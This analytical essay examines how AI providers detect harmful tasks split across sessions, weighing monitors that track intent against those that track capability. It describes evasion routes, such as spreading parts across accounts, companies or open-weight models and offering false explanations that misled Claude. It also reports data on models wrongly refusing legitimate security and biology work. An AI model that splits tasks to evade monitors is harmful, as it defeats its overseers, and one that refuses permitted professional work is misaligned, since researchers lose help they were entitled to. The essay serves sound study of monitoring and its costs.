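Azarafrooz's argument comes from information theory. A user's goal, *G*, shapes the prompt, *P*. The prompt leads to the agent's actions, *A*, which leave traces in a log, *L*. Each step can lose information about the goal but can't add any, so

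I(G; P) ≥ I(G; A) ≥ I(G; L)

I(G; P), the mutual information between the goal and the prompt, measures how much reading the prompt reduces uncertainty about the goal. If someone asks for a summary of a letter to use in a birthday speech, the purpose is in the request but may not be in the summary. A monitor that reads requests can also act before the model produces anything. Magnet has to wait for the output, so in the five-component example it flags the user only after the model has supplied the fourth component.

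The inequality is correct under these assumptions, but it doesn't measure how much information a prompt contains, which may be very little if the user has worded the request to look innocent. It also applies to a perfect reader, who never does worse by reading more, while real models can be misled. When Azarafrooz's reworded sessions presented the activity as authorised work, Claude often accepted that explanation, even though details such as file names and web addresses had not changed.

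Isak and Dressman prefer capability mainly because a user can easily claim to be a student, a novelist or a security tester, but needs the same outputs to carry out the harmful task whatever they claim. Magnet reads only what the assistant produced, so it avoids most of the user's explanations.

However, people with legitimate projects may need the same outputs, so Reworr's criminal hacker and penetration tester could have identical records. Isak and Dressman accept that intent matters, but propose tracking it separately so that each company can decide how much weight to give it and a convincing excuse does not erase the record of what the user obtained.

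No experiment has settled the dispute. Magnet and the compression-based detector differ in how they store evidence as well as in what they read, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tracking capability. Within single conversations, Pramod and colleagues found that monitors detected split tasks almost equally well whether they judged the user's intention or the agent's actions. A better test across sessions would compare two versions of Magnet, one that fills in its record from the assistant's outputs and one that uses the user's requests instead. If false explanations reduced the recall of only the second version, that would be good evidence for tracking capability.

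### New accounts and shared accounts

Both the BSD buffer and Magnet need sessions to be linked to a single user. If someone obtains the five components through five accounts, each record reaches only 20 percent and Magnet flags none of them. Isak and Dressman tested only attackers who each used a single account. They suggest that a company could instead link sessions by payment method, device or internet address, which are harder to change than a user name.

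Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that using many accounts has drawbacks for the attacker. Each new account takes effort and may need a new means of payment, and frequent switching may look unusual. Stricter identity checks would make new accounts harder to open.

Well-resourced groups can evidently afford many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts, spreading traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. Their customers included AI developers trying to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic detected one of these copying campaigns while it was still running, so even a large network of accounts can leave a recognisable pattern. But copying a model takes far more traffic than a harmful task split into seven parts, which may take only seven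 requests and so may be harder to detect.

Linking accounts too readily, however, combines different people's activity into one record. If colleagues in an office share an internet address, Magnet would merge their sessions, as it would for the shared account in Anthropic's biology case.

### Sharing information between companies

In the example with five components, if someone gets A and B from one company and C and E from another, each company has a record of 40 percent of the components, below the 80 percent needed for a flag.

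Companies share some information with each other. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six companies in the initial pilot. They may use the information they receive to profile attackers and to compile "indicators of compromise", which are technical traces of a known attack.

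The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of attacks on safeguards, and safety protocols. The Forum also plans to try sharing with other leading AI developers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), those three companies use the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

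This kind of sharing helps once a company has recognised an attacker. If OpenAI bans a group and passes on its technical traces, Anthropic can search its own records for the same group. But if each company has received only harmless-looking parts of a task, none of them has a threat to report. There is no public evidence that companies pool records of ordinary-looking requests to find tasks split across their services.

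Companies could in principle exchange Magnet's yes/no entries instead of whole conversations, but they would still need to know which accounts belonged to the same person and to settle privacy and legal questions. The Forum warns that members will share less if they fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or losing a competitive advantage, and it has deliberately kept its own agreement narrow.

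### Models that leave no record

If a person runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has a record of the requests. How much this matters depends on how much of a harmful task such a model can do alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues gave the BSD biology questions to several large open models, first alone and then with a stronger commercial model answering the split questions.

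| Open model | Correct alone | Correct with help from GPT-5 | Correct with help from Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 73% | 73% | 85% |

Llama scored poorly on its own partly because it refused some questions. Qwen3 did as well on its own as with GPT-5's help, so an attacker using Qwen3 would have gained nothing on this test by sending requests to GPT-5, where OpenAI could monitor them. Help from Gemini 2.5 still added 12 points.

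These are only multiple-choice questions, and the models are all old now. But as open models improve, attackers will probably need commercial ones for fewer parts of a task, which leaves companies with fewer requests to join.

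## What detection costs people with legitimate purposes

If Maria's friends and neighbours compared notes, they would notice that somebody had been asking about Saturday, folding chairs and bakeries. But a colleague organising a christening could have asked the same three questions. Refusing to answer would protect the secret but also deny the colleague help with finding chairs and a cake.

### The same requests from different people

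Suppose 200 people ask a model how examiners date old paper, how ink ages and how to compare two signatures. 120 of them are forensic science students, 50 are writing crime novels, 20 examine documents for a living and 10 are forgers. An observer who knew these numbers and reasoned correctly would give each person a 5 percent chance of being a forger.

Security work has the same problem. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be a company's routine test or an intruder's first step. The paper argues that refusing on the basis of apparent intent blocks harmless defensive work and still lets disguised attacks through. It proposes scoring each request on five properties, including how much it would help an attacker, how much it would help defenders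 and how often legitimate users make it. This avoids guessing at motives, but a harmful task split into common, useful-looking parts would probably pass.

In biology, developing a treatment sometimes involves a dangerous step. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

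### How many flags are right

The share of a monitor's flags that are right depends on its recall *r*, its false-positive rate *f* and the share of users with a harmful goal, *b*:

share of flags that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The table takes the 94 percent recall from Pramod and colleagues' test of a monitor on split tasks and applies it to 10 million users, of whom 1 in 10,000 has a harmful goal.

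| False-positive rate | Harmful users flagged, of 1,000 | Harmless users flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 940 | 999,900 | 1 in 1,065 |
| 1% | 940 | 99,990 | 1 in 107 |
| 0.1% | 940 | 9,999 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 940 | 1,000 | 1 in 2 |

Better recall hardly increases the share of flags that are correct. A monitor that caught every harmful user at a 10 percent false-positive rate would be right in only one of 1,001 flags. The lower rows also overstate this share, because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms usually means catching fewer harmful users. If recall fell to 50 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, one flag in 21 would be right.

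False alarms also build up over time. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, and its mistakes are independent, someone who has 100 conversations has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one wrong flag. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because they fall mostly on people whose work is close to something dangerous. A virologist might be wrongly flagged every week, while most other people might never be.

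### Responding to an uncertain flag

A provider can act on a weak flag if the response is mild enough. Let *p* be the probability that the flag is right, *H* the harm that the response would prevent and *C* its cost to an innocent user. The response is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)C

At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, there are about 1,064 wrong flags for every right one, so flagging does more good than harm only if the harm prevented by each right flag, *H*, is more than 1,064 times the harm to each innocent person. At 0.1 percent, the threshold falls to about 11 times. Helping to prevent a pandemic would easily meet either threshold, while stopping an insulting poem would probably meet neither. Much of the disagreement between people who prefer caution and people who prefer access is about the size of *H*, and the two sides often have different subjects in mind.

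| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Weakness against a harmful user |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the purpose | Having to explain, perhaps about something private | The user can lie |
| Answer in less detail | A less useful answer, sometimes without knowing why | Several partial answers can add up |
| Send to human review | Delay, and a stranger reads the conversation | The answer may already have gone out |
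| Refuse | No help at all | The user can reword the request or go elsewhere |

Human review is practical only when flags are rare. At ten minutes each, the million flags in the top row of the earlier table would take about 167,000 hours to review, or a year's work for more than 80 people. The 11,000 flags at a 0.1 percent false-positive rate would take one person most of a year.

Anthropic has used a version of the reduced answer on a large scale. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. It knew that most of the people affected would be legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026, it retrained its classifier to allow more harmless requests, which reduced these fallbacks by about 85 percent, but professional research in fields such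 as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model.

That reduction supports both sides. Most of the original fallbacks were avoidable, as critics would expect. But Anthropic needed several weeks of work with outside experts to identify them, and people could use the model for everything else in the meantime.

Even human investigators can be unsure what a user intends. In Anthropic's biology cases, the company banned the accounts but withheld the scientists' names, partly because it was uncertain of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. It had other grounds for acting, since it said the scientists had evaded its regional restrictions and obscured the purpose of their research.

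### Harmless conversations that start badly

*Useless but Safe?* has the fullest measurements of wrongful caution over several turns. Simulated users opened with a question that sounded malicious. Some then explained their harmless purpose, while others only pushed back, rephrased the question or made small talk. A judge model scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a conversation counted as harmful if any reply scored 4 or more.

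| Model | Need met by first reply | Need met, no explanation | Need met, with explanation | Harmful at first reply | Harmful by the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 29% | 50% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 43% | 65% | 4% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 31% | 57% | 18% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 50% | 75% | 9% | 65% |

Asking users about their purpose restores much of the help that innocent users lose, but the amount of extra harmful material this produces varies greatly between models. After an explanation, Haiku gave far more help and produced little extra harmful material. Qwen3-Next became even more useful, but two thirds of its conversations ended up containing something harmful.

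The explanations are only partly responsible for that. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to produce a bad reply, and Qwen3-Next's average harm score rose by 2.4 points when users gave explanations and by 1.8 points when they gave none. The model seems to become less cautious as the conversation goes on, whatever the user says.

Refusing at the start brought no lasting safety benefit in these tests. Conversations that began with a complete refusal ended up about as harmful as those in which the model helped from the beginning. That result may not hold for attackers, because some of them would give up after a refusal.

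The cost to innocent users also depends on how they react. When users gave a reason for asking, the model's replies met 16.4 percentage points more of their need than its average reply did. When users complained about being refused, replies met 7.1 points less than average and were no safer. Models are right not to comply because of pressure alone, but a frustrated user has no way of knowing that explaining would work better than complaining.

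People who prefer caution can point to *TAF-MED* (2026), which tested models in 4,000 medical conversations where the user said they planned to treat themselves. The share of replies with unsafe guidance rose from 26 percent at the first turn to 63 percent at the second. Of the conversations that began safely, 61 percent later became unsafe. Follow-up questions that sounded educational were among the most likely to produce unsafe guidance, and questions about obtaining the medicine were the least likely. The person at risk in these conversations was the user, who had no wish to harm anybody.

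Training a model to resist gradual escalation can make it refuse harmless requests, though how much depends on the method. When Fengpeng Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with their method's strongest setting instead of its default, refusals of safe prompts rose from 17 to 48 percent, while the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell only from 27 to 24 percent.

Those safe prompts were single messages, so they can't show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless follow-up questions. Tests on whole conversations give better evidence, but their results are mixed. Miah and colleagues' model almost never flagged harmless conversations as manipulative, while TurnGate blocked 17 percent of them even with its more precise labels. A direct test would run the conversations from *Useless but Safe?* on one model before and after it was trained to detect escalation.

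### Security and biology professionals

For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of them. This figure is somewhat raised because the researchers counted vague answers as refusals. The models most often refused to help with the work that mattered most in the competition, and the refusal rate reached 44 percent for prompts about making systems harder to attack.

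Models refused 21.8 percent of prompts in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers. When the researchers removed the claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent, but they seem to have reworded only the prompts that had failed, so part of the drop may come from trying again. They also report that models refused 50 percent of prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with attack vocabulary, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts, too few to support a conclusion.

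More recent reports are individual accounts, so they can't show how common the problem is. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researchers could no longer use Anthropic's Claude Code for work it had accepted days earlier. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several old sessions and got the same error each time. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being blocked after asking about patterns in the settings of a common programming tool. In biology, LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who called the daily experience of using leading models "one of frustration".

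Anthropic said in October 2026 that its generally available models block most cyber work by design, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction" for some researchers.

Campbell and colleagues argue that the burden falls on the wrong people, because attackers can use models without safeguards while defenders mostly use models that have them. This argument is strongest where freely available models are nearly as capable as commercial ones. It is weaker for Fable 5, which Anthropic believes could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere.

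### Verified access

If a conversation can't show whether someone is a penetration tester or a criminal, the provider can look for evidence outside it. In verified-access programmes, professionals prove who they are and what they do, and the provider then relaxes some safeguards on their accounts. AppSec Santa (2026) describes how Anthropic's safeguards blocked an analysis of a computer worm but allowed the same work after the company approved the application for verified access.

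Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
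| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a redacted report, contract or client reference. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that even approved users may be wrongly blocked.

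An honest applicant can also be turned down. According to an earlier version of the terms, Anthropic considers where an organisation operates, whether somebody could force it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, risk and intended use, and approval is not automatic. Applicants' answers also become part of their contract with OpenAI, so a statement of purpose carries more weight there than in a chat, where lying carries no penalty. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For biology, OpenAI offers special access only to select institutions that already have service agreements.

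Verifying some users also makes a flag stronger evidence against everyone else. Suppose that 100 penetration testers and 10 criminals send the same series of requests, so each sender has a 9 percent chance of being a criminal. If 90 of the testers get verified, 10 testers and 10 criminals remain, and the chance rises to 50 percent. The monitor becomes much more useful without any improvement to the model. But the ten remaining testers, who may be students or work in a country where they can't get approval, look far more suspicious without having changed their behaviour. Novelists can't avoid suspicion by getting verified, because they have no programme to apply to.

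Verifying someone's identity doesn't prove that their purpose is good, either, because an employee can misuse approved access and a thief can steal it. Helton, who was approved within days under the April version of the programme, called the vetting less than robust and reported that the model would still write ransomware, which the programme prohibited. The current version has stricter requirements for the higher tiers, including background checks and phishing-resistant logins.

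### Keeping and linking histories

A company that wants to find tasks split across sessions has to keep some information about every user, including the 9,999 in 10,000 who have no harmful goal. People discuss illnesses, legal disputes and unreleased products with chat assistants. Some keep separate accounts for good reasons, and linking accounts by payment method or device would undo that separation.

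Business customers had enough bargaining power to object. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days of data retention for all traffic, even for customers whose contracts promised none, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic promised to log any human access to the data, to delete nearly all of it after 30 days and not to train on it. In September, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that companies had complained that the rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information.

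Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which *Made with Fable 5.1* announced. Customers store the records in their own cloud accounts and by default carry out any human review themselves. They can also hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without retention. The Stack reports that Anthropic's systems still monitor the stored data for misuse, and that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

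This answers the objection to Anthropic holding the records, but not an objection to automated monitoring itself. It also does little for individuals, because Anthropic designed it for businesses. An independent researcher who applies for Defense Access normally has to prove their identity and accept data retention. OpenAI may similarly restrict its most permissive cyber tools for customers whose privacy settings prevent it from seeing how they use them.

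Stronger privacy can make split tasks harder to find. If each business keeps its own records, joining requests from several businesses is probably harder. Storing only yes/no entries, as Magnet does, would keep much less of what people wrote. However, the entries would list the dangerous components that each person had supposedly obtained. An innocent researcher might mind a leak of that list more than a leak of the conversations, which would at least show why they had asked.
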